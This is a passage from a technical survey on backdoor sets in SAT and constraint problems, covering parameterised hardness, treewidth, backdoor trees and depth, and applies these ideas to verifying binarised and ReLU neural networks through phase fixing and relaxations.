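The smallest sets in the previous section's measurements came from sub-solvers that apply unit propagation or similar rules. Szeider proved in *Backdoor Sets for DLL Subsolvers* (2005) that detection is W[P]-complete for both weak and strong sets if the sub-solver uses unit propagation, pure literal elimination or both. W[P] is the top level of the W-hierarchy, where the circuits may have any depth. Gaspers and Szeider report that limiting clauses to three literals does not make detection easier.

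Szeider's proof uses a problem about circuits of AND and OR gates, in which the wires may form loops. An AND gate comes on when all the gates feeding it are on, an OR gate comes on when at least one is, and a gate that is on stays on. The problem is to decide whether we can switch on $k$ gates by hand so that all the others come on.

Consider three gates, where $g_1$ is the AND of $g_2$ and $g_3$, $g_2$ is the OR of $g_1$ and $g_3$, and $g_3$ is the AND of $g_1$ and $g_2$. If we switch on $g_1$, $g_2$ comes on, and then $g_3$ does. If we switch on $g_2$ instead, nothing more happens, because $g_1$ and $g_3$ each need the other to be on first.

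To turn this into a formula, we give each gate a variable and write its rule as clauses:

$$(\lnot g_2 \lor \lnot g_3 \lor g_1), \quad (\lnot g_1 \lor g_2), \quad (\lnot g_3 \lor g_2), \quad (\lnot g_1 \lor \lnot g_2 \lor g_3).$$

If $g_1$ is true, unit propagation makes $g_2$ true and then $g_3$, in the same way that the gates switch on, but making every variable false also satisfies the formula. To rule that out, we give each gate variable $g$ its own new variable $y$ and add the clauses $(g \lor y)$, $(\lnot g \lor y)$ and $(g \lor \lnot y)$. All three hold only when $g$ and $y$ are both true, but each has two literals, so unit propagation cannot start from them until $g$ or $y$ has a value. The only satisfying assignment now makes every variable true, and unit propagation reaches it exactly when the chosen gates switch on all the rest. In this slightly simplified version of Szeider's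 construction, $\{g_1\}$ is a weak backdoor set and $\{g_2\}$ is not.

Szeider extends the result to strong sets by adding, for each variable $v$, a twin $v^*$ and the clauses $(v \lor v^*)$ and $(v \lor \lnot v^*)$. Whichever value $v^*$ takes, unit propagation makes $v$ true. The twins of a weak backdoor set therefore form a strong backdoor set of the same size.

The search-tree method fails here because the effects of fixing a variable can travel through the whole formula. When propagation stops too early, the variable that would restart it may be far from any remaining clause, and no small group of variables is sure to contain it. Szeider concludes that finding smallest sets much faster than by brute force is very unlikely in the worst case. But W[P]-hardness is evidence only against running times of the form $f(k) \cdot n^c$. An algorithm that takes, say, $n^{k/2}$ steps could still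 exist, although it would be slow for $k = 12$ and thousands of variables.

### Constraints on variables with many values

Constraint satisfaction problems generalise SAT to variables with more than two values. Each variable takes a value from a finite list called the domain, and each constraint specifies which combinations of values a group of variables may take. The number of variables in the group is the constraint's arity. If the domain has $d$ values, a backdoor set of $k$ variables leads to $d^k$ cases instead of $2^k$.

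Researchers define many easy classes of constraints by a closure rule. For max-closed constraints, taking the larger value in each position of two allowed combinations must produce another allowed combination, so a constraint that allows $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 2)$ must also allow $(2, 3)$. Other classes use other operations in place of the maximum.

Carbonnel and colleagues study classes whose operations return $v$ whenever all their arguments equal $v$, as the maximum does. Most of the easy classes of interest have this property. They prove that strong detection is NP-hard for all these classes, even when each constraint involves only two variables. It is also W[2]-hard with $k$ as the parameter, even when the instance consists of a single constraint, if the constraint's arity and the domain can grow.

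Their positive results treat the maximum arity $r$ as a second parameter. Suppose that, for some fixed $h$, a problem belongs to the base class whenever every group of $h$ of its constraints does. If a candidate set is not yet a backdoor, some group of $h$ constraints still falls outside the base class. That group involves at most $rh$ variables, and at least one of them must join the set. Branching on which one to add gives a search tree with at most $(rh)^k$ leaves, so detection is FPT in $k + r$. The condition holds, for example, for a union of $h$ classes that each have one closure operation.

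It fails for the class of constraints that arc consistency, a standard propagation method, is guaranteed to solve. Carbonnel and his co-authors link constraints into chains whose parts are each in the class but fall outside it when combined. Fixing any one variable along a chain breaks the chain. The chains can be arbitrarily long, so the obstructions have no size limit even when each constraint has only two variables, and detecting a small backdoor is again W[2]-hard.

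These chains introduce new values at every link, so the domain grows with the instance. Gaspers and colleagues treat the size of the domain as a third parameter, alongside $k$ and the arity, and obtain an FPT algorithm for a wide range of closure rules. Detection is W[2]-hard if either the domain size or the arity is not a parameter. Their algorithm first lists every operation on the domain. There are 19,683 two-argument operations on three values and $10^{100}$ on ten, so the algorithm is only of theoretical interest unless the domain is tiny.

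### Smaller sets or findable sets

Suppose we extend Horn so that a case also counts as easy when it contains a contradiction, meaning a clause whose literals are all false. For the graph colouring formulas, 12 variables are then enough instead of 1,000, but Gaspers and Szeider report that detecting a strong backdoor set goes from FPT to W[1]-hard, even with three literals per clause. When $k$ may be large, the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, so its "yes" answers are unlikely to have short certificates.

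The table gives the status of detection for several base classes, both for clauses of any length and for clauses of at most three literals. The contradiction check does not affect weak sets, because a contradictory formula is not satisfiable.

| Base class | Weak, any length | Weak, three literals | Strong, any length | Strong, three literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horn, two-literal | W[2]-hard | FPT | FPT | FPT |
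| Horn with contradiction check | W[2]-hard | FPT | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Renamable Horn | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | open in 2013 |
| Unit propagation | W[P]-complete | W[P]-complete | W[P]-complete | W[P]-complete |

In these results, classes defined by the form of individual clauses give strong backdoor sets that we can find but that are often too large to use. Classes defined by what a solver can do give smaller sets, but no known method finds the smallest ones efficiently in every case.

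But a solver may not need the smallest set. In a 2013 talk on Gaspers and Szeider's results, Gaspers asked whether a set of size $k + 1$ or $2k$ might be easy to find when one of size $k$ is not. An algorithm guaranteed to find a somewhat larger set would still make SAT fixed-parameter tractable, and such algorithms exist for formulas close to having bounded treewidth. The hardness proofs also concern formulas built to be difficult, so a solver might still find good sets in formulas from applications.

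None of these theorems is about neural networks. When we fix the phases of some ReLU neurons and use a linear program to decide the rest, the base class depends on what the solver can do. Fixing one phase can also determine others, as $a$ determined $b$ in the toy network, much as assigning one variable in a formula can force others through unit propagation. A neuron with hundreds of inputs also resembles a long clause or a constraint of high arity. These similarities suggest that finding the smallest set of neurons to fix is hard in the worst case, but a proof would need a reduction that produces networks instead of formulas.

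## Treewidth, backdoor trees and binarised networks

The base classes so far restrict the form of individual clauses or depend on the rules a solver applies. A formula can also be easy to solve because of how its clauses are connected. If it consists of small parts that share few variables, a solver can work through them one at a time and keep only the information required for the next part. Treewidth measures how far a formula can be divided this way.

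### Treewidth

The incidence graph of a formula has a node for each variable and each clause, with an edge wherever a variable occurs in a clause. Take these four clauses:

$$C_1 = (x_1 \lor x_2), \quad C_2 = (\lnot x_2 \lor x_3), \quad C_3 = (\lnot x_3 \lor x_4), \quad C_4 = (\lnot x_4 \lor \lnot x_1).$$

The graph is a ring of eight nodes: $x_1, C_1, x_2, C_2, x_3, C_3, x_4, C_4$ and back to $x_1$. A solver can go round the ring and store only the values of $x_1$ and the variable just reached. After $C_1$ and $C_2$, every combination of $x_1$ and $x_3$ is possible except both false. After $C_3$, the same holds for $x_1$ and $x_4$. $C_4$ rules out both being true, which leaves two combinations, so the formula is satisfiable.

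This method is a form of dynamic programming. The table of remembered combinations has at most four rows, however long the ring is. With 1,000 variables, the method computes about 4,000 rows in total instead of checking $2^{1000}$ assignments.

A tree decomposition extends the idea to other graphs. It is a tree whose nodes are sets of graph nodes, called bags. Both ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain a given node must form a connected part of the tree. The width is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any decomposition. For the ring, the bags $\{x_1, C_1, x_2\}$, $\{x_1, x_2, C_2\}$, $\{x_1, C_2, x_3\}$ and so on, joined in a line, form a decomposition of width 2.

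When a node is missing from the next bag, the solver can drop it, because it appears in no later bag. Each row of a bag's table records a value for every variable in the bag and whether each clause in the bag is already satisfied, so at treewidth $t$ the table has at most $2^{t+1}$ rows. For any fixed $t$, finding a decomposition and deciding satisfiability both take linear time.

Graphs without cycles, called forests, have treewidth at most 1. A square grid with $n$ nodes on each side has treewidth $n$. A graph made of two groups of $n$ nodes, with every node in one group joined to every node in the other, also has treewidth $n$.

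### Why treewidth and backdoor size are independent

Dreier, Ordyniak and Szeider (2022), in *SAT Backdoors*, use a chain of clauses that has small treewidth but needs large backdoor sets:

$$(x_0 \lor \lnot y_1 \lor x_1) \land (x_1 \lor \lnot y_2 \lor x_2) \land \cdots \land (x_{n-1} \lor \lnot y_n \lor x_n).$$

Its incidence graph is a tree, so the treewidth is 1. Every clause has three literals, two of them positive, so a backdoor set to Horn or to two-literal formulas must contain a variable from every clause. No variable occurs in more than two clauses, so the set has at least $n/2$ variables.

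An $n \times n$ grid with a variable at each node and a clause $(\lnot x_u \lor \lnot x_v)$ for each edge gives the opposite case. Its treewidth is at least $n$, but all the clauses are Horn, so the smallest backdoor set is empty.

### Backdoor sets into bounded treewidth

*Strong Backdoors to Bounded Treewidth SAT* (Gaspers and Szeider, 2013) combines the two ideas by taking formulas of treewidth at most $t$ as the base class. Its example again starts from a grid with a variable at each node and a clause on each edge. A new variable $x$ is added to every clause, positively if the edge is horizontal and negatively if vertical. Setting $x$ to true satisfies the horizontal clauses and leaves separate columns, while setting it to false leaves separate rows. The remaining formula has treewidth 1 in both cases, so $\{x\}$ is a backdoor set even though the whole formula has treewidth at least $n$.

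A grid of side 100 gives 19,800 clauses. If we add two new positive variables to each clause and use them nowhere else, $\{x\}$ is still a backdoor set to treewidth 1, but a backdoor set to Horn now needs at least 19,800 variables, one for each clause. So neither the formula's treewidth nor the size of its smallest backdoor set to Horn would show that it is easy.

Assigning a few variables can greatly lower a formula's treewidth only by satisfying clauses, which removes them. Deleting $k$ variables without satisfying any clauses lowers the treewidth by at most $k$, so deleting a small set of variables can leave a small treewidth only if the treewidth was small to begin with.

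For fixed $k$ and $t$, the algorithm of Gaspers and Szeider takes time proportional to the cube of the formula's length. It either finds a backdoor set of at most $2^k$ variables or proves that none of size $k$ or less exists. If the formula's treewidth is below a certain threshold, dynamic programming finds a smallest backdoor set directly. Above the threshold, by a theorem of Robertson and Seymour, the graph contains a large wall, a grid-like pattern resembling brickwork.

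The algorithm cuts this wall into many smaller ones that share no nodes and each have treewidth above $t$. Under every assignment, a backdoor set must remove at least one node from each small wall. A variable can do this in two ways:

- It may be a node of the wall itself. Since the walls share no nodes, $k$ variables can damage at most $k$ walls like this.
- It may lie outside the wall but occur positively in one of its clauses and negatively in another. Either value then satisfies a clause and removes it.

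Most of the walls must therefore be damaged by variables outside them, and because only $k$ variables are available, the same few must damage many walls. Gaspers and Szeider use this to compute a limited set of candidates that contains at least one variable from every backdoor set of size at most $k$.

The algorithm then branches, much as it would for Horn. For each candidate $x$, it sets $x$ to true and to false and searches both remaining formulas for backdoor sets, with $k - 1$ in place of $k$. The two sets may have nothing in common, so it has to keep both, together with $x$. If $s(k)$ is the largest possible size of the resulting set, then $s(k) = 1 + 2s(k-1)$, which gives $s(k) = 2^k - 1$.

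For $k = 10$, the result may contain 1,023 variables. With the published formulas, the threshold has more than $10^{17}$ digits even for $k = t = 1$. The theorem shows that SAT is fixed-parameter tractable in $k$ and $t$ together, but nobody could run the algorithm as written.

Gaspers and Szeider asked whether an FPT algorithm could find a set of size $k$ exactly. Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues answered this in November 2026 in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*. For $t = 1$, their algorithm runs in time $2^{2^{O(k)}}$ times the length of the formula. For every fixed $t \ge 2$, exact detection is W[1]-hard, even with three literals per clause. So for treewidth bounds of two or more, finding a somewhat larger set is fixed-parameter tractable, but finding the smallest probably is not.

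An earlier proof had suggested that even $t = 1$ was hard, but it relied on clauses that contain both a variable and its negation. Such clauses are always true, and solvers delete them at the start. Bilyk and her co-authors also show that a much better dependence on $k$ would give a faster algorithm for 3-SAT than those OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026.

Detecting weak backdoor sets is W[2]-hard even for treewidth 1, unless the formula's structure is restricted. Limiting clause length is enough to avoid this hardness, and *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (Dreier, Ganian and colleagues, 2026) extends this positive result to some formulas with long clauses and many connections.

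### Backdoor trees

Fixing all $k$ variables in a backdoor set gives $2^k$ cases. A backdoor tree can reduce this number by ending a branch once the remaining formula is in the base class. Each inner node tests a variable, with one branch for true and one for false, and the formula at each leaf must be in the base class. The sub-solver runs once per leaf. If the smallest backdoor set has $k$ variables, the smallest tree has between $k + 1$ and $2^k$ leaves. Branch-and-bound verifiers build similar trees by splitting on neuron phases, as a later section describes.

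Ordyniak, Schidler and Szeider (2024), in *Backdoor DNFs*, construct formulas for which the saving is exponential. The base class is Horn, and the clauses are

$$(a_i \lor p) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, s, \qquad (a_1 \lor \cdots \lor a_s \lor q_j \lor \lnot p) \ \text{ for } j = 1, \ldots, 2^s - s.$$

The smallest backdoor set is $\{a_1, \ldots, a_s\}$. A tree that tests only these variables needs all $2^s$ leaves, because the clause $(a_i \lor p)$ is not Horn until $a_i$ has a value.

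Now suppose the tree tests $p$ first. If $p$ is false, the long clauses are satisfied and only the single literals $a_i$ remain, so this branch ends. If $p$ is true, the short clauses are satisfied and the tree tests $a_1$, then $a_2$, and so on. As soon as one of them is true, every remaining clause is satisfied. If all of them are false, only the single literals $q_j$ remain. The tree therefore has $s + 2$ leaves, which for $s = 20$ is 22 leaves instead of 1,048,576.

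The better tree uses one more variable than the smallest backdoor set. A search for the smallest set would leave out $p$, so minimising the number of variables can miss the proof that needs the least computation. Ordyniak and his co-authors prove that finding a smallest tree is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of leaves, for both Horn and two-literal formulas.

### Backdoor DNFs

A backdoor DNF splits a formula into cases that need not come from a tree. Each case fixes some of the variables and must leave a formula in the base class. The cases may overlap, but together they must cover every assignment. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, which is an "or" of groups, each made of literals joined by "and". Each group describes one case.

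Suppose $s$ variables are arranged in a circle. If they are neither all true nor all false, then somewhere a false variable comes just before a true one. So $s + 2$ cases cover every assignment: all true, all false, and one case for each neighbouring pair. Ordyniak and colleagues build a formula that each of these cases reduces to a Horn formula, but whose smallest backdoor tree has $2s$ leaves. They conjecture that the gap can be exponential for other formulas.

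They also compared the two measures on formulas from planning, graph colouring and other areas. For Horn with a contradiction check, the DNFs had on average 0.15% as many cases as the trees in one group of 99 graph colouring formulas, 53% for vertex cover formulas and 95% for a group about learning parity functions. Neither search guarantees a smallest result, so the ratios partly reflect how well each search works. They used a SAT solver to find the DNFs because this also works for base classes that are unlikely to have a fixed-parameter algorithm, such as Horn with a contradiction check. For plain Horn and two-literal formulas, finding a smallest DNF is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of cases $k$, but the bound on the running time includes a factor of about $2^{3^{k-1}}$, which is about $2 \times 10^{24}$ for $k = 5$.

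### Backdoor depth

Fixing a variable can also break a formula into components that share no variables. A solver can then decide each component separately, and the formula is satisfiable if all of them are. Mählmann, Siebertz and Vigny (2021), in *Recursive Backdoors for SAT*, build this into a measure now known as backdoor depth:

- A formula in the base class has depth 0.
- If a formula has several components, its depth is the largest depth among them.
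- Otherwise, we choose the best variable to fix. The depth is one more than the larger of the depths that its two values leave.

Given a splitting of depth $d$, solving the formula takes $2^d$ times a polynomial, regardless of how many variables the components use in total.

The chain of clauses above shows the difference. Fixing a variable $x_i$ in the middle separates the two halves. If $x_i$ is true, it satisfies both clauses that contain it, and if it is false, each of those clauses keeps two literals, only one of them positive. We can then split both halves in the same way. Each step removes two clauses from a chain and halves what is left, so a chain of 1,022 clauses has depth at most 9, but its smallest backdoor set to Horn has 511 variables.

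Ganian, Ramanujan and Szeider (2017), in *Backdoor Treewidth for SAT*, exploit such chains differently. They allow a backdoor set of any size and measure the treewidth of a graph that joins two backdoor variables whenever the rest of the formula connects them. This treewidth is 1 for chains of any length, while their depth grows slowly. Other formulas have bounded depth but unbounded treewidth by this measure.

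Mählmann and his co-authors could use bounded depth only when the base class consists of formulas with no variables left. In 2022, Dreier and colleagues extended this to Horn and two-literal formulas. Their algorithm takes linear time for each fixed $d$, but may return a splitting of depth $2^{2^{O(d)}}$ even when one of depth $d$ exists. As with treewidth, the theorem identifies a large class of easy formulas but does not give a practical way to solve them.

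### Binarised networks as formulas

In a binarised network, each weight is 1 or −1 and each neuron outputs a single bit, rather than a real number as in a ReLU network. This saves memory and computation on small devices. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced an exact translation of such networks into Boolean formulas.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, write a neuron with input bits $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, weights $w_i$ and a whole-number constant $b$ as

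$$y \leftrightarrow \left( w_1 x_1 + \cdots + w_n x_n + b \ge 0 \right).$$

Since $-x_i$ equals $\lnot x_i - 1$ when true counts as 1 and false as 0, we can replace every negative weight by a negated literal and adjust the constant. The neuron then checks whether at least a certain number of its literals are true. For example, $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1 \ge 0$ holds exactly when at least two of $x_1$, $\lnot x_2$ and $x_3$ are true. Six clauses express this:

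$$(\lnot y \lor x_1 \lor \lnot x_2), \quad (\lnot y \lor x_1 \lor x_3), \quad (\lnot y \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3),$$
$$(y \lor \lnot x_1 \lor x_2), \quad (y \lor \lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_3), \quad (y \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3).$$

The first three ensure that if $y$ is true, no two of the literals are false. The other three ensure that if $y$ is false, no two are true.

Written this way, a neuron that needs 50 true literals out of 100 would take more than $10^{29}$ clauses. Practical encodings add variables that keep a running count, so the number of clauses grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Even so, Yang and his co-authors report that a network with a few hundred neurons can produce a formula with millions of variables and clauses.

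To verify robustness, we add the requirements that at most $\epsilon$ input bits differ from a reference input and that the output changes. The network is robust if the resulting formula is unsatisfiable. Theorems about SAT therefore apply directly to these formulas, but the problem is still hard in general. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether any input produces a given output is NP-complete, by building a network with one neuron for each clause of a formula.

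The input bits are always a backdoor set for unit propagation, because their values force the outputs of the first layer, then those of the second, and so on. For an image of 784 black or white pixels and a formula with a million variables, this set contains fewer than 0.1% of the variables. But it has $2^{784}$ assignments, so it is no more useful than the backdoors in the padded formulas of Hemaspaandra and Narváez. The specification can reduce the number of assignments to check. If at most two pixels may change, there are only 307,721, but if five may change, there are about 2.5 trillion.

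### Why dense layers have large treewidth

In a dense layer, every neuron takes all the previous layer's outputs as input. Suppose 100 neurons share the same 100 input bits. If we treat each neuron as a single constraint, the incidence graph joins all 100 inputs to all 100 neurons and has treewidth at least 100. Splitting the neurons into clauses does not lower this bound, because we can merge each neuron's clauses, helper variables and output back into one node, and merging connected nodes never increases treewidth. Dynamic programming would then need tables with about $2^{101}$ rows.

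Fixing a few inputs does not help much either. In the grid example, fixing one variable removed half the clauses, because a clause disappears as soon as one of its literals is true. But a neuron that needs 50 true literals out of 100 is undecided until at least 50 inputs have values. After we fix any 40 inputs, all 100 neurons still depend on the other 60, so the treewidth is at least 60. For layers like this, no small set of inputs is a backdoor set to small treewidth.

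Narrow or sparsely connected binarised networks can have small treewidth. For narrow networks with real-valued signals, this hope fails, as a later section explains.

### Decision diagrams and specialised solvers

Another way to use the Boolean structure is to compile it into a binary decision diagram. Like a decision tree, the diagram tests input bits one at a time, but it uses a fixed order and merges branches that lead to the same remaining problem. A single pass through the finished diagram can find a counterexample or count all of them.

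One neuron compiles easily, because the diagram only has to track how many literals have been true so far. If the neuron fires when at least 50 of its 100 literals are true, the diagram needs 2,550 test nodes, one for each combination of 0 to 49 true literals and 0 to 50 false ones. A diagram for several neurons that read the same bits may have to track all their counts together, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

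Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compiled networks for handwritten digits into decision diagrams and into a more general form that is often smaller. This let them compare two networks trained on the same data, which were both very accurate but differed greatly in robustness. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, compiled networks block by block and used the diagrams to measure robustness. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) obtained smaller diagrams by allowing a diagram to test a variable more than once.

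More recent SAT solvers handle a neuron as one constraint instead of thousands of clauses. If a neuron's output must be true and one more false literal would make it false, the solver makes all the remaining literals true at once. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier exact methods based on general SAT solvers and counters handled only hundreds of neurons in a few layers, while an earlier solver with built-in neuron constraints handled thousands.

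Their own solver also produces proofs that a separate program can check. On robustness benchmarks, it gave checked proofs for 99% of the queries that had no counterexample, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. For counting counterexamples, the share of queries with a checked answer rose from 4% to 86%.

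## Fixing the on/off states of neurons

In a ReLU network the signals are real numbers instead of bits, but we can fix the neurons' on/off states much as a SAT solver assigns variables.

### One linear program per combination of phases

As in the toy network, fixing the phase of every hidden neuron removes all the maximum operators. The sum inside each neuron and the network's output are then affine functions (linear plus a constant) of the input $x$.

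The phases we chose are correct only for some inputs. Let $z_j(x)$ be the sum that neuron $j$ computes. We need $z_j(x) \ge 0$ for each neuron we fixed as active and $z_j(x) \le 0$ for each one we fixed as inactive. These linear inequalities and the limits on the input define a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. A linear program finds the largest value of the output on this region. If the polyhedron is empty, no allowed input produces that combination of phases, and the case passes. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) verify networks this way in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, solving a linear program for each region on which the network is affine.

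We do not have to try both phases of every neuron. If each input $x_i$ of a neuron lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, its sum $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ cannot fall below

$$l = \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i + b,$$

and swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives an upper bound $u$. Applying this layer by layer bounds every neuron in the network. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is always active and we can replace it with its sum. If $u \le 0$, we can replace it with 0. Such neurons are called stable. Only the unstable ones, with $l < 0 < u$, need two cases.

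The $k$ unstable neurons therefore form a backdoor set. Once we fix their phases, we can solve the remaining problem by linear programming, so verification takes at most $2^k$ linear programs for each inequality in the output condition. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that this worst case halves each time better bounds make a neuron stable.

These simple bounds can make a neuron look unstable when it is not. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two neurons that compute $x + 2$ and $-x + 2$. Their outputs lie in $[2, 3]$ and $[1, 2]$, so interval arithmetic puts the total in $[3, 5]$. But both neurons are always active, so the $x$ terms cancel and the total is always 4. If a third neuron subtracts 4.5 from this total, the interval bounds suggest it could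 be active or inactive, but its value before the ReLU is always −0.5, so it is always inactive.

In the third layer of their digit classifiers, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5%. A version that cancels terms as in the example overestimated it by less than 36.8%. The size of this backdoor set thus depends on both the network and how much effort the verifier puts into computing bounds.

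### The mixed-integer encoding and the triangle relaxation

Solvers rarely list all $2^k$ cases. They usually give each unstable neuron a binary variable $a$, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. With $y$ for the neuron's output, the constraints are

$$y \ge z, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le u a, \quad y \le z - l(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 1$, the first and fourth constraints force $y = z$. If $a = 0$, the second and third force $y = 0$. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

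If we let $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, we get an ordinary linear program that is easy to solve but less precise. For a given $z$, the two upper limits on $y$ leave most room where they meet, at $a = (z - l)/(u - l)$. The constraints then amount to

$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

On a graph of $y$ against $z$, this is a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The neuron's true behaviour is the two lower sides, and the rest of the triangle consists of points the neuron never produces. The linear program is therefore a relaxation, since it allows everything the network can do and more. If the relaxation meets the specification, so does the network. If it does not, the verifier has to stop without an answer or split the problem further.

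The error can be large. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a neuron that adds up its inputs. With 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, the sum lies between −100 and 100. Setting half the inputs to 1 and half to −1 makes both the sum and the output 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 50. The error at this point grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

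### Backdoor sets relative to a relaxation

A relaxation can prove a specification without being exact, as long as it rules out all violations. We can therefore look for a smaller set of unstable neurons such that, for every choice of their phases, the relaxation alone proves the specification. This is a backdoor set whose sub-solver is the relaxation.

If the specification is true, the set of all unstable neurons qualifies, because fixing all of them makes the relaxation exact. If the specification is false, no set qualifies, since at least one case contains a counterexample. A set that qualifies still does so after more neurons are added. Fixing another phase only adds constraints, so the linear program's maximum output cannot increase.

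Here is a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

$$p = \max(0, x), \qquad q = \max(0, 2x), \qquad y = 2p - q.$$

The specification is $y \le 0.5$. It holds because $q$ is always twice $p$, so the output is always 0. But both neurons are unstable, and the triangles bound them separately, with $p \le (x + 1)/2$ and $q \ge \max(0, 2x)$. At $x = 0$ the relaxation allows $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0$, which gives $y = 1$. It can therefore prove only that $y \le 1$, which is too weak to verify the specification.

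Fixing the phase of $p$ makes $q$ stable. If $p$ is active, $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so the sum inside $q$ lies between 0 and 2 and $q$ is active. Then $y = 2x - 2x = 0$. If $p$ is inactive, $x$ lies between −1 and 0, $q$ is also inactive, and $y = 0$ again. Two linear programs, one for each phase of $p$, prove the specification, so $\{p\}$ is a backdoor set relative to the triangle relaxation.

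Whether $\{q\}$ is one too depends on whether the verifier recomputes the bounds after each split. The table gives the best upper bound on $y$ over both cases:

| Phase fixed | Original bounds kept | Bounds recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| $p$ | 0 | 0 |
| $q$ | 1 | 0 |

With the original bounds, fixing $q$ still leaves the point $x = 0$, $p = 0.5$, $q = 0$ feasible in both cases. The two neurons behave differently because their output weights have opposite signs. To maximise $y$, the linear program makes $q$ as small as it can, since its weight is negative, and the bottom of the triangle matches the neuron's true behaviour. It also makes $p$ as large as it can, which moves $p$ into the part of the triangle that the neuron never reaches.

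*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) turns this into a rule for the last hidden layer. Only unstable neurons with positive outgoing weights need a binary variable when finding the largest output, and only those with negative outgoing weights need one when finding the smallest. The set of neurons to fix therefore also depends on the specification. For example, to prove $y \ge -0.5$ with the original bounds, we would have to fix $q$ instead of $p$.

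A verifier that needs both limits uses each neuron's binary variable in only one of the two computations, so each computation has half as many on average. This saves the most time when the signs of the weights are balanced. With 20 unstable neurons in the last layer, 10 with positive weights and 10 with negative, the two computations need at most $2 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ linear programs. If all 20 have positive weights, they need up to $2^{20} + 1$, or about a million. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the new encoding alone cut verification time by up to 34.4%.

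They also conclude that, unless P equals NP, no such saving is possible in earlier layers. This applies to encodings that must give exact bounds in general, so a set that has to prove only one specification of one network can still be much smaller.

### Margins and separate parts

How many neurons we have to fix depends on how loose the specification is. In the example, the relaxation proves $y \le 1$ without any splitting, so we don't have to fix any neurons for that specification.

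Suppose we take 1,000 copies of the example, each with its own input, and add up their outputs. The relaxation gives an upper bound of 1,000 on the total, and fixing neuron $p$ in one copy lowers this bound by 1. To prove that the total is at most 990.5, we need to fix only 10 of the 2,000 unstable neurons, which gives 1,024 cases.

To prove that the output is at most 0.5, we have to fix 1,000 neurons. Stopping early does not help, since any case with one copy left unsplit still has a bound of at least 1. The method therefore needs $2^{1000}$ linear programs, even though the network's output is always 0. If we instead bounded each copy separately and added the results, we would need two linear programs per copy, or 2,000 in total. Backdoor depth uses the same kind of independence in formulas. Trained networks seldom split so cleanly into independent parts, but the example shows that many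 small errors in different places can be worse for this method than a few large ones.

### Stronger relaxations need smaller sets

A stronger relaxation can make the smallest set smaller, as a stronger sub-solver can in SAT. Anderson and colleagues replace the triangle with the tightest relaxation of a single neuron, which uses the neuron's individual inputs as well as their weighted sum. It has exponentially many inequalities, but a fast procedure finds the most useful ones as they are needed. On 100 robustness problems for a small digit classifier, the standard encoding failed to finish 79 within 30 minutes. The tighter relaxation cut the average time from 1,233 seconds to 174.

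Solvers for mixed-integer programs also add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude only points the network cannot produce. A cutting plane can link neurons in different layers, whereas the triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found instances on which the best specialised verifiers were still splitting neurons when they ran out of time, but a general solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without splitting at all. Where the solver did not split, the empty set is a backdoor set relative to its stronger relaxation.

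### Partial encodings

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* by Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) comes closest to using such sets in practice. To bound a neuron, their method chooses $K$ unstable neurons in earlier layers, gives only those a binary variable, and uses the triangle for the rest. Each bound then requires at most $2^K$ linear programs. The method computes bounds layer by layer, so that each can use the earlier ones, and chooses the $K$ neurons with a score of the kind described in the next section.

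They tested this on six networks not trained to be easy to verify. With a time limit of 2,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, left 20 to 58% of the images undecided. Stopping it early and applying the partial encoding to the images still undecided reduced this to 8 to 15%, at an average of 46 to 420 seconds per image.

Here too, the worst case of $2^k$ linear programs for $k$ binary variables can greatly overestimate the work needed. In one test on a network with 16,634 ReLU neurons, 60 neurons were given binary variables. The worst case was $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$, linear programs, but the commercial solver Gurobi finished in about five minutes because it could discard most combinations early.

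These results suggest that a few dozen well-chosen neurons often account for much of the relaxation's error. They do not establish how small the backdoor sets are, because Liao and colleagues choose a different set for every neuron they bound and do not check whether a smaller set would be enough.

### How hard is it to find the smallest set?

Brute-force search is as impractical here as it is for formulas. Among 1,000 unstable neurons there are about 166 million sets of three, each with eight combinations of phases, so checking them all requires solving about 1.3 billion relaxations. At a millisecond each, which is optimistic for a network of this size, this would take 15 days for sets of three and more than 8,000 years for sets of five.

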